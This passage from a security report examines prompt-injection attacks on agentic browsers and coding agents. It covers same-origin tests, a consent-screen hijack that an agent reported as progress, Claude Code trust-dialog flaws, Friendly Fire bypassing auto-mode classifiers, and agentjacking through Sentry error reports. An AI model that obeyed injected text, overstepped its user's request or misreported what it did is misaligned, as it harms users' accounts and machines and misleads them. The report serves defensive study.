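Microsoft mainly recommends authenticating every caller to a local control interface, whatever its origin. ClawJacked shows that this authentication needs a strong secret and a limit on guesses, with no exceptions for local callers. Even a strong secret offers little protection against an agent that can read the file where the user keeps it.

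Microsoft also recommends an allowlist of the programs that a tool may launch as MCP servers, but does not mention adding one to AutoGen Studio. This limits what an attacker can do after getting past authentication, if the list is narrower than the one the IBM testers got around. An allowlist is harder to apply to OpenClaw, because many people install OpenClaw to run whatever commands their tasks require.

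The remaining proposal is to give the browsing agent a separate identity from the developer's by running it under a different operating-system account or in a container or virtual machine. A separate account can keep the agent away from the developer's files, but it may not stop AutoJack, because all accounts on a computer normally share the same localhost and a page the agent opens may still be able to reach the developer's tools. A container or virtual machine usually has its own localhost, and The Hacker News recommends running AutoGen Studio and a browsing agent in separate ones if they have to be on the same computer.

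Isolating a browsing agent would not have stopped ClawJacked, because the malicious page was open in the person's own browser. In that case, it is more useful to restrict OpenClaw itself. Oasis advises organisations to find out which machines run it, review each installation's credentials and abilities, and revoke those it does not need.

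## Agentic browsers and the same-origin policy: the University of Washington tests and Chrome's design

AutoJack used an agent's browser to reach a program on the developer's machine. A page that influences an agentic browser may also be able to reach the user's other websites, because browsers enforce the same-origin policy against scripts, while an agent reads pages with the browser's own access or by looking at the screen as the user does.

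In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven products handle this problem: Brave Leo AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested the latest stable version of each on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. All the agents are built into their browsers except Claude for Chrome, which is an extension. Atlas appears twice in the results because its optional Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate pages, behaved differently from its ordinary chat.

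### Asking an agent about Alice

The researchers built simple pages about someone named Alice and put them on two domains. Each page named different animals that Alice liked. One page mentioned cats and contained a frame (a page displayed inside another page) that mentioned horses. If an agent looking at the outer page answered that Alice liked cats and horses, it must have read the frame.

Similar questions showed whether an agent read other tabs or text further down the page. To test logged-in pages, the researchers used a page whose text depended on a cookie, a small record that a site uses to recognise a returning user. They also checked whether the agent read what the user had typed, filled in text fields on request, and obeyed instructions written on the page.

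The University of Washington researchers counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an agent did not show the behaviour, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. A "yes" in the results is therefore more reliable than a "no", because an agent marked "no" might have shown the behaviour on another attempt or with different wording.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Sees pages as the logged-in user does | Enters text on pages at the user's request |
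|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | Yes | After permission to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, in its logged-in setting | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | Yes | No |
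| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except passwords |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read frames from other sites. The other products did not read frames even from the page's own site, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. These four were also the only ones that could act on pages, so the agents that could do most for the user generally crossed the most boundaries. Copilot in Edge was an exception, because it could not act on pages or see frames but still read tabs from other sites without asking.

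Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read passwords the user had typed, even though the page displayed them only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts inside any page or frame, because its extension has permission to access every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous capability a browser agent might have, since it amounts to arbitrary code execution within a website, though not on the user's machine.

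### An agent that cannot and an agent that will not

The tests recorded what each agent did, which may be less than it could do. An agent may ignore a frame because the browser never gives it the frame's contents, in which case no injected text can change the result. Or the model may receive the contents and not use them, in which case a better-written injection might succeed. An outside tester usually can't tell the two cases apart.

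The researchers found clues to how some products restrict access to frame content. Firefox displays the prompt it sends to the model, which included the outer page's text but no sign that a frame existed. Copilot consistently answered that the page had no frames, which suggests that it never received them, although the researchers could not see its input. Outside Agent Mode, Atlas sometimes included frame content in early trials but not in the official ones. That inconsistency suggests a restriction in the model, which is the weaker kind.

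The researchers also tested whether agents would follow instructions on a web page. They asked each agent to do whatever a test page specified, which was to fill in two text fields. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini did not, which the researchers attribute to the models' training and rules. The researchers were testing basic responsiveness and did not try to write sophisticated injections, so these refusals are weak evidence that the agents would resist a determined attacker.

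### A rule that depends on the model's judgement

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's central argument is that when an agent can both read one site and write to another, only the model's ability to recognise and ignore hostile text keeps the two sites apart. Against an attacker who can influence the agent, the same-origin policy is therefore only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

They demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, the agent read a frame embedded from another site and entered what it found into the page, which sent it to the attacker's server. They also showed the reverse, in which a hostile frame collected content from the page around it. The reverse is more worrying in practice because many ordinary pages contain frames from advertisers, whereas sites with private information often refuse to load in frames,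 and browsers may withhold the user's cookies from those that do load.

Atlas was the only product the researchers attacked end to end. They used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined their report because it lacked what the company considered a full injection. In Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the conditions for the same attack but no working injection.

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the security company's April 2025 audit of Comet for Perplexity. When a user asked the agent to summarise a page the auditors controlled, it opened the user's Gmail account and sent the contents to the auditors' server. The audit helped Perplexity close these gaps before Comet launched, according to its security lead.

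*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the released product. In the main test, an agent first helped the user with private information on one site, such as a bank or email account, then did an unrelated task on a second site where an attacker had planted text. The attack did not need a shared frame or an open tab, because the agent's history still contained what it had read on the first site.

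The University of Washington researchers paired imitations of ten kinds of private site with imitations of five kinds of public site, and ran each pairing three times in Comet and Atlas. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaks were most frequent on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page rather than just a post or comment. Three runs are too few to say much about any one pairing, but the totals leave little doubt that both products had the weakness.

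Some leaks don't require an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on that page. The page contained a frame from another site with private information in it. The agent copied that information into the box in every run, because it took the user's loosely worded request to include the frame. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent instead visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted text.

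Roesner and Kohlbrenner's formula therefore, if anything, slightly overstates the protection, because a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection could still carry data across sites by mistake. They also point out that if a user once asked about a fake bank website, an agent with memory of past chats might later give the fake site's phone number as the bank's own, because the number's source is no longer in its memory.

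### Compromised accounts, uncompromised machines

These attacks let the attacker take data from the user's accounts or act in them without running the attacker's code on the user's machine. The browser's sandbox keeps working, and the operating system detects nothing unusual. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that an assistant misled by a page acts with the user's full privileges in every logged-in session, including banks and company systems, according to Tom's Hardware.

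The damage can still outlast the browsing session. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) studied consent screens, where an account holder approves another company's request for access. Services rely on the account holder being the one who clicks approve. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A two-sentence note on that page led the agent to a consent screen on another site, where it approved a third party's request and then reported this to the user as progress. In another test, the agent set the account's billing events to be sent to an address chosen by the page's author.

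Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. They never attempted it in the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the hostile one. Even with an added instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 consent attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5. The test server never asked for a password or a second confirmation, which some real services require before granting sensitive access. Hossen also found that the success rate changed with the model and the wording of the note, so 73 out of 73 is not an estimate of how often a real attack would work.

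These cases belong in a comparison with RCE because the agent is a confused deputy whether it has a command line or a browser session. Much of what an attacker would look for on a personal computer is also stored in online accounts. An attacker who can read the victim's email and approve access requests may have little reason to run a program on the victim's laptop.

Agentic browsers can also make ordinary browser exploits more powerful. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions, and found that all of them trusted messages from renderers too much. An attacker who controlled one renderer could therefore use the agent to act on other sites, without the second flaw that an exploit chain normally needs.

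Such an attacker may not need to find a new renderer flaw either. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. It does not name the affected browsers.

### Four trust zones

The same post from Trail of Bits offers a general model of how data moves through an agentic browser. It divides the system into four trust zones:

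- **Chat context:** the conversation and the agent's working state on the user's machine.
- **Third-party servers:** the computers that run the model, usually belonging to the vendor or its supplier.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including pages and files that attackers control.

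Every tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of movement that can violate the boundaries. *Injection* brings untrusted text into the chat context. *Context in* brings in private data from a website. *Reverse context in* uses the chat to change something in the user's browsing, such as which account is logged in. *Context out* puts data from the chat into a request that an outsider can observe.

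An attack's severity depends on which of these movements it combines. With injection alone, the auditors could make an agent state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Injection and context out together can leak the conversation. Adding context in also exposes the user's accounts. The Washington attack on Atlas used all three. The hostile page injected the instruction, the agent read the frame into its context, and the form sent the frame's contents out. The model is useful to developers because removing any one of those movements would have stopped the theft.

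Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two older web flaws. In cross-site scripting, a site displays an outsider's text, such as a comment, without neutralising the code in it, and the visitor's browser runs that code as if it came from the site. An agent that obeys text in a message behaves in a similar way. The auditors showed this by sending an Instagram direct message that led an agent to leak details from the recipient's account. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile site causes the browser to send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached, so the request appears to come from the user. Similarly, an agent may open a logged-in site because of instructions on a different page.

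The comparison is accurate about the harm, but the old fixes only partly apply. Developers prevent cross-site scripting by converting the characters that mark code into harmless ones, but instructions to an agent can be in ordinary English, which has no such characters. They usually prevent request forgery by checking that a request came from the site's own form. As Hossen points out, an agent opens and submits the genuine form as the user would, so the check passes.

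For this reason, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list was empty, and only to the listed origin if there was one. If there were two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

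Ordinary code could enforce this rule without relying on a model's judgment, but the rule would also prevent a lot of what people want from these products. For example, an agent could not read a recipe on one site and order the ingredients from another. Google uses a similar example to explain why agents have to work across sites. A simpler option in the same post is to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies, which protects the user's accounts because the agent cannot access them.

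### How Chrome checks its agent

Google tried to keep cross-site tasks possible. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, published that December, starts from the premise that the model planning the agent's actions reads untrusted pages and is therefore inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google trains this planner on known attacks and uses techniques that steer it towards the user's instructions, but most of the design consists of checks around it. In the full design, a task goes roughly as follows:

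1. **Chrome decides which sites the task needs.** A "gating function" sorts relevant origins into two sets. The agent may only read from read-only origins. On read-writable origins it may also click and type. If a frame comes from an origin in neither set, Chrome does not show it to the model.
2. **The planner reads the permitted content.** Meanwhile, a classifier examines each page for prompt injection and can block actions based on content that it judges hostile.
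3. **The planner proposes an action**, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart.
4. **A separate model checks the action.** This model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It sees only a description of the action and none of the page's content, so text on the page cannot address it directly. If it rejects the action, the planner tries a different one, or returns control to the user after repeated failures.
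5. **Chrome checks any move to a new site.** A variant of the critic decides whether the new origin is relevant. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses that the model has written to known public ones, since an attacker could have the model hide private data in an address.
6. **The user approves sensitive steps.** Chrome asks before the agent opens certain sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.

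The critic draws partly on CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind. The critic's task is simpler than the planner's because it only approves or rejects one action, but it also has less information, so an action can look reasonable from its description even when the reason for taking it came from an attacker.

The origin sets are the part of Chrome's design closest to the same-origin policy. Once Chrome has chosen them, the browser can block the agent's access to all other origins, even if an attacker has manipulated the planner. But unlike a renderer's fixed sandbox policy, an origin set depends on a judgement about what the user's task requires, and it can grow while the agent works.

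The origin sets also limit where data can go, but they don't match each piece of data to its proper destination. If a task requires reading the user's email and posting on a forum, both origins are in the sets, and a hostile forum post could contain instructions to publish something from the email. The origin sets would not prevent this, though the critic or the user might.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to defend against this case. It labels data with its origin and keeps the label as the agent processes the data. If the agent is about to write labelled data to a different origin, SOPGuard stops it and prompts the user. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced leaks on their tests to zero and slowed the agent by about 2% to 6%. The drawback is that users have to answer more prompts, particularly in tasks that are supposed to move information between sites.

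### Chrome's design and the Washington results

The Washington tests began about seven weeks after Google published this design. In those tests, Chrome with Gemini read frames from another site. Under the full design, the model should not have been able to see a frame from an unrelated origin.

The likely explanation is that Google, by Parker's account, had first shipped a simpler version that tracked only read-writable origins, so it could limit where the agent acted but not what it read. Alternatively, Chrome might have classified the frame as relevant because the user had asked about the page that contained it. The origin sets may also apply only when the agent carries out a task, and the frame test was a plain question about a page. The result therefore shows that the read protection was not working in the case tested, but not that anyone broke the full design.

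Other results are consistent with the published design. Gemini read other tabs only when the user shared them, and its Auto Browse mode did not follow the test page's instructions. The most useful measurement would be how often the critic or the confirmations stop an attack that has already succeeded against the planner, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not make it because they had no injection that worked on Gemini.

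Chrome's origin sets depend on which origins are relevant to a task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also write that it is unclear how Chrome decides this and how well the decision would withstand malicious input. Parker partly answers the second question, since the gating functions never see web content. But the planner, which proposes new origins, does see it. An attacker who misleads the planner can influence which sites it requests, even if they cannot directly manipulate the function that approves them.

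How much this matters probably depends on how specific the user's request was. If the task is to buy a particular T-shirt, a request to open the user's email is easy to reject. But in Hossen's billing test, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide. Visiting the settings page and registering an address both fit that request, and the only problem was that the user had never chosen the address. Hossen did not test Chrome, so it is unknown whether Chrome's critic would have rejected the registration.

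Roesner and Kohlbrenner do not expect confirmation prompts to make up for these weaknesses. They cite studies in which people overlooked security warnings, and others in which frequent prompts made people less careful. They would rather browsers isolate agents by origin, track where information came from, and reserve some actions for an interface that only a person can operate. Chrome already does something like the last of these when it asks the user to take over at the payment step.

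### Changes since February 2026

ChatGPT Atlas, the one product that the Washington researchers attacked end to end, no longer exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported on 10 July that OpenAI was closing it less than a year after launch. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas was to stop working on 9 August, and its agent features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app, with a separate extension for Chrome. The desktop app supports multiple tabs and account logins, so what its agent can carry between sites matters there too. The Atlas results don't establish this, because the app may handle frames and history differently.

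Chrome's agent has kept the same overall design. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the critic, the limits on origins and the human approvals as parts of Auto Browse in August. It does not mention separate read-only and read-writable sets, so it is unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the model. For businesses, Google has added controls that apply an employer's data rules to the agent as well as the employee, so the agent cannot, for instance, export data that the employee is not permitted to export. These controls help contain a misled agent, but they do not separate two sites that the employee is allowed to use.

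Perplexity has tightened Comet after another set of findings, which the security company Zenity reported to Perplexity and the password manager 1Password between October 2025 and February 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults*, Perplexity added a fixed rule that stops the agent from opening files on the user's computer by itself, improved its detection of injections, and let administrators turn the agent off on sensitive sites. The rule about local files is the strongest of these measures because it does not depend on the model's judgement. It restores part of the separation between web pages and the machine, but it does not keep one website's data from another, and Wang and colleagues were still reporting leaks of that kind from Comet in June.

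The remaining entries in the table may also be out of date. Chrome gained Auto Browse while the tests were under way, which changed its result for entering text from "no" to "yes". The researchers' paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In an FAQ last updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner more mildly advised caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts in any page. They judged Brave, Edge and Firefox safer at that point, largely because those browsers' agents could do less.

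## Coding agents on a developer's machine: when reading a project can lead to running it

A coding agent reads, writes and runs code in a developer's project. Like other agents, it has its user's access unless something confines it, and a developer's access is usually broad. The agent can open the developer's other projects and the ordinary files where many developer tools keep keys and passwords. If the developer has logged in to GitHub or a cloud provider from the command line, the agent's commands can use that login. The agent can often reach the company's internal network too.

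Some products limit this inheritance. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex starts with network access off and runs locally in a sandbox that typically covers only the current project. Agents can also ask the user before running commands, but users often turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start in a mode that skips them.

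### From reading to running

Reading source code doesn't run it, but most of the jobs developers give to agents involve more than reading. To check a bug report, an agent tries to reproduce the bug. To review a change, it may install the project's dependencies, build the software and run the tests. Tests, build scripts and many package installers run code that their authors chose. An agent asked to look at an unfamiliar project can therefore end up running it within a few steps, without the developer ever deciding to do so.

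Even checking a tool's version number can be enough to run a project's code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw in which Claude Code could check the version of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, before the developer had said whether to trust the folder. Yarn read the project's configuration during the check, and that configuration could make it run code from the project. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

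### NVIDIA's watering hole

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA's researchers showed how an outsider could exploit this. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* defines a computer-use agent as one that can act autonomously on a machine "with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user". The definition covers agents that run commands as well as those that move a mouse, so it includes most coding agents. NVIDIA argues that nobody can confidently predict what an agent will do with a given request, because the model picks each action as it goes.

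The researchers used a watering-hole attack, in which the attacker plants something in a place the victims already visit, here an open-source project on GitHub. Outsiders can often open issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) on such projects, and agents have good reason to read both. The standing instructions for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, told the model that issues and pull requests contain useful information.

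For the demonstration, the researchers invented a data-analysis library and posted issues to it, posing as an outsider. One issue described a bug and included instructions to run something to reproduce it. When a user asked for help with the open issues, a demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent followed those instructions, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Anthropic had released that version with a warning to run it only in an isolated environment. Cursor recognized the danger in the same issue, warned the user and refused to follow the instructions.

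Cursor did less well with a pull request that added a malicious package. When the user asked for a review of the open pull requests, Cursor installed the package to test the change, and the installer ran the attacker's code.

A human reviewer could have made the same mistake. Installing a package to test a change is normal practice, and developers were installing malicious packages long before coding agents existed. But here the user had asked only for a review, and the agent decided to install the package.

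NVIDIA recommends that developers "assume prompt injection" and, much like Microsoft, treat all model output as attacker-controlled. It considers a fixed workflow that leaves the model little to decide the safest option. Failing that, it recommends that a person approve sensitive commands. An agent that must work without oversight should run in a separate virtual machine with limited network access and little company data. NVIDIA considers a development container on the same computer weaker protection.

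The advice on isolation is the most useful part, because it works whatever the model does. NVIDIA also says companies can restrict Cursor to an allowlist of commands. That would have stopped the malicious package only if the list left out the package installer, which most developers would want their agent to have.

### CVE-2025-59536: a settings file that contains commands

In NVIDIA's tests, the model still had to choose to run something. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code that did not depend on the model making that choice. All three involved settings that can be stored in a project's repository so that a team can share them. Anyone who can change the repository can change those settings.

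Some of Claude Code's settings contain commands. A "hook" is a command that runs automatically at a set point, perhaps to tidy the formatting after each edit. A project can also list MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running commands that the project supplies. Whoever writes a project's settings file therefore decides what runs on a colleague's machine, but Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers tend to see configuration as metadata and rarely review it as carefully as code.

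Claude Code's main safeguard was a dialog asking users who started it in a new folder whether they trusted the files there. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected another prompt before any hook ran. But once they accepted the dialog, a hook from the project opened the calculator without another prompt. Anthropic treated this as a problem of wording. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) calls the original warning insufficient, and Anthropic rewrote it to make clear that accepting the dialog allows files to run without further confirmation.

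The next flaw was worse because the user's answer to the trust dialog made no difference. A project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, and Claude Code acted on that approval at startup. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened on top of the dialog before the user had answered it. Check Point, the researchers' employer, identifies this flaw as CVE-2025-59536.

The third flaw exposed data but did not run code. Before the user answered the dialog, a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server, including the user's API key for Anthropic's paid service. An attacker with a stolen key could gain access to files that a whole team kept in a shared workspace.

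| Flaw in Claude Code | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Advisory or CVE published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after an unclear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| MCP servers started before consent (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| API key sent before consent (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 |

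Check Point waited until 25 February 2026 to publish the details. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) lists versions before 1.0.111 as affected by CVE-2025-59536 and gives it a severity score of 8.7 (high). The attacker only needed the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. CISA's assessment on the day of publication recorded no exploitation. Anthropic's fix makes MCP servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings, and users with automatic updates received it.

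This flaw was in Claude Code's harness and did not involve the model. The harness had allowed a project's own settings to determine whether the project counted as trusted by the user.

The repair follows a simple rule that a coding tool should use nothing from a project until the user has agreed. Applying it everywhere is hard because so many parts of the tool read project files. The Yarn flaw broke the rule in November 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) records another violation in March 2026. In that case, Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust dialog, so a malicious project could prevent the dialog from appearing.

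### How older editors handled project code

Code editors had this problem before agents did. In Visual Studio Code, a project can define tasks in a `.vscode` folder, and some can start when the user opens the project. In 2021, Microsoft added Workspace Trust, which asks whether the user trusts the project's authors and disables tasks, debugging and many extensions until the user agrees. The version-control program Git avoids part of the problem by not copying a repository's hooks when someone downloads it, but Claude Code's hooks are copied with the project so that teams can share them. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise developers to inspect both the `.vscode` and `.claude` folders before opening an unfamiliar project.

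The older solution works for settings files but does not cover everything an agent reads. A person can read all of an untrusted project in an editor's restricted mode, and a sentence in the documentation cannot make the editor run a program, but a coding agent that reads the same sentence may act on it. Even if Claude Code ignored every setting in a project, the project's ordinary text would still reach a model that can run commands.

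### Friendly Fire: asking an agent to check a library

A developer who is unsure about a stranger's code might sensibly ask a coding agent to check it. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of much of the AI industry, published an attack on this use called Friendly Fire. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added files that made an attacker's program look like a routine part of the review. When they asked an agent to test the library's security, it ran the program without asking for approval.

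The tests covered Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products ran on Linux without plugins, MCP servers or custom configuration. The attack used no settings file, so the fixes to the trust dialog did not apply.

The attack depended on an automatic mode. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review, a classifier or a second agent decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the user. These modes are a compromise between asking the user to approve every command and running every command without review. The user also had to point the agent at code that an attacker had altered, although attackers do sometimes compromise popular libraries.

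Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 detected something wrong with the added files but ran the program anyway. The researchers report repeating the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so the study shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to take over more of the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known use of the technique in real attacks.

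The Codex result is harder to interpret because the AI Now Institute reports execution on the host system but does not specify whether the attacker's program ran inside Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the main agent stays inside its usual sandbox in this mode, and that the reviewer replaces the user only for requests to go beyond it. The program could therefore have run inside the sandbox, possibly without network access, or outside it after the reviewer agreed, which would be much more serious.

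### The vendors' position and the change of default

Friendly Fire fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policies, but the researchers informed both companies. ITPro asked the companies for comment for its article *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* and had received no reply when it published.

Anthropic gave some idea of its view in its reply to a different researcher, Johann Rehberger. He reported an attack in which Claude Code, asked to summarise a web page, ended up running an attacker's code. He tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. He paraphrased Anthropic as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier.

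That position matters more now than it did in July. News coverage of Friendly Fire described the automatic modes as opt-in, but on 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Its reason was that relying on people to approve commands is worse. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People also grew less careful as they saw more prompts.

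Anthropic had the company Trajectory Labs test prompt injection separately, using 72 scenarios Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review succeeded 5.83% of the time.

Anthropic's post does not mention Friendly Fire, and its results should not be read as an answer to it. Both studies included Sonnet 5, and Friendly Fire worked on it. The Trajectory Labs attacks aimed at harms such as data theft, fraud and phishing, and had been optimised against an older Claude model. An agent can resist all of those attacks and still run a program that appears to be part of its assigned task.

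Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, reached a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve commands, but wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He worries about a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a package that turns out to be malicious, and doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

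### Unfit for critical work, or badly configured?

Based on its experiment, the AI Now Institute draws the sweeping conclusion that agentic AI is "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains". Its researchers were responding in part to a June 2026 US executive order promoting AI tools for cyber defence, and to similar programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. They argue that no model update can solve the problem, because models cannot reliably distinguish the material they are examining from the instructions they should follow. They also reject human approval as a remedy, because tired or inexpert reviewers would miss the attack. Anthropic's own figures on its testers support this objection.

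Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI agrees that training will not remove the weakness but disputes the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames a common setup in which one process, restrained only by a classifier, reads untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems. If those powers were separated, agents could still be used for defensive work.

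The experiment supports Mahammadli's narrower reading. It tested two products in particular modes, and an attacker would have gained very little from an agent running on a disposable machine with no keys and no network. Malware analysts already run hostile programs on such machines. The AI Now Institute replies that sandboxes also have flaws, and cites two recent ones in Claude Code's sandbox. But its researchers did not attempt an escape, and needing a second flaw makes an attack harder, as the history of browser exploits shows.

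Isolation protects the machine but doesn't make the agent's review more accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the altered library contained any prompt injection, both models missed it. If a power company relies on an agent to decide which libraries are safe to install, a wrong verdict could let malicious code into the plant even if the agent's own sandbox works. The AI Now Institute's warning covers agents that can run code and agents whose output informs safety-critical decisions, and the second risk is harder to reduce with better configuration. That is a good reason not to make an agent's approval the only check. An agent may still be useful as one check among several, because a reviewer that sometimes misses an attack can still find real bugs.

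### Agentjacking: hostile text from a connected service

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, described an attack it called "agentjacking", which can succeed while an agent works on the developer's own project. Developers may therefore not be safe even if they keep agents away from strangers' code, the precaution that Friendly Fire might suggest.

The hostile text came through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report using a key in its code, where any visitor can find it. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it only lets the holder submit reports, not read them.

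That design was reasonable when a developer read the reports. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that many developers now connect a coding agent to Sentry through MCP and ask it to fix outstanding errors. An attacker can submit a false report containing instructions, which the agent may mistake for Sentry's own advice on fixing the error and carry out with the developer's privileges. The developer trusted Sentry when connecting it, but anyone could have written the text it passes on.

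Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it. In what TechSpective (2026) calls a controlled test, agents at more than 100 organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion, acted on an error that Tenet had injected. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration against an invented project, because the companies had set up these agents for their own work.

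Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. An organisation is at risk only if its developers also connect an agent to Sentry and let that agent run commands, and nobody has published a count of organisations where they do. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) describes a single fake report as hijacking agents across 2,388 organisations, but Tenet's count doesn't establish that.

The usual defences for a developer's machine offered little help. Security software scans for malicious files or unusual connections, but here an authorised agent ran a command under the developer's own account. A folder-trust dialog does not help either, because the developer has good reason to trust the project.

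Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. A filter can stop reports that resemble known attacks, but it cannot reject everything that looks like an instruction, because genuine error reports are full of code, file names and technical advice. Withdrawing the public keys would break the service, since browsers need them to report crashes. Other monitoring services accept public reports in the same way, according to TechSpective. Until agents can track who wrote each part of a tool's output, developers would do better to let an agent read and explain error reports in a session that cannot run commands, and to decide for themselves what to run.

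## Coding agents in build pipelines: when a public issue reaches release credentials

Software projects also run coding agents in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, package and release software when a code repository changes. An outsider can sometimes start one of these agents by posting on the project's public page. Credentials used elsewhere in the same pipeline may let whoever holds them publish software to all the project's users.

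### How a pipeline works and which secrets it holds

The cases below involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. A project's maintainers write workflows, files that list the steps to run and the event that starts them, such as a change to the code, a set time each night or a new issue. When that event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner, which typically copies the repository, carries out the steps and shuts down.

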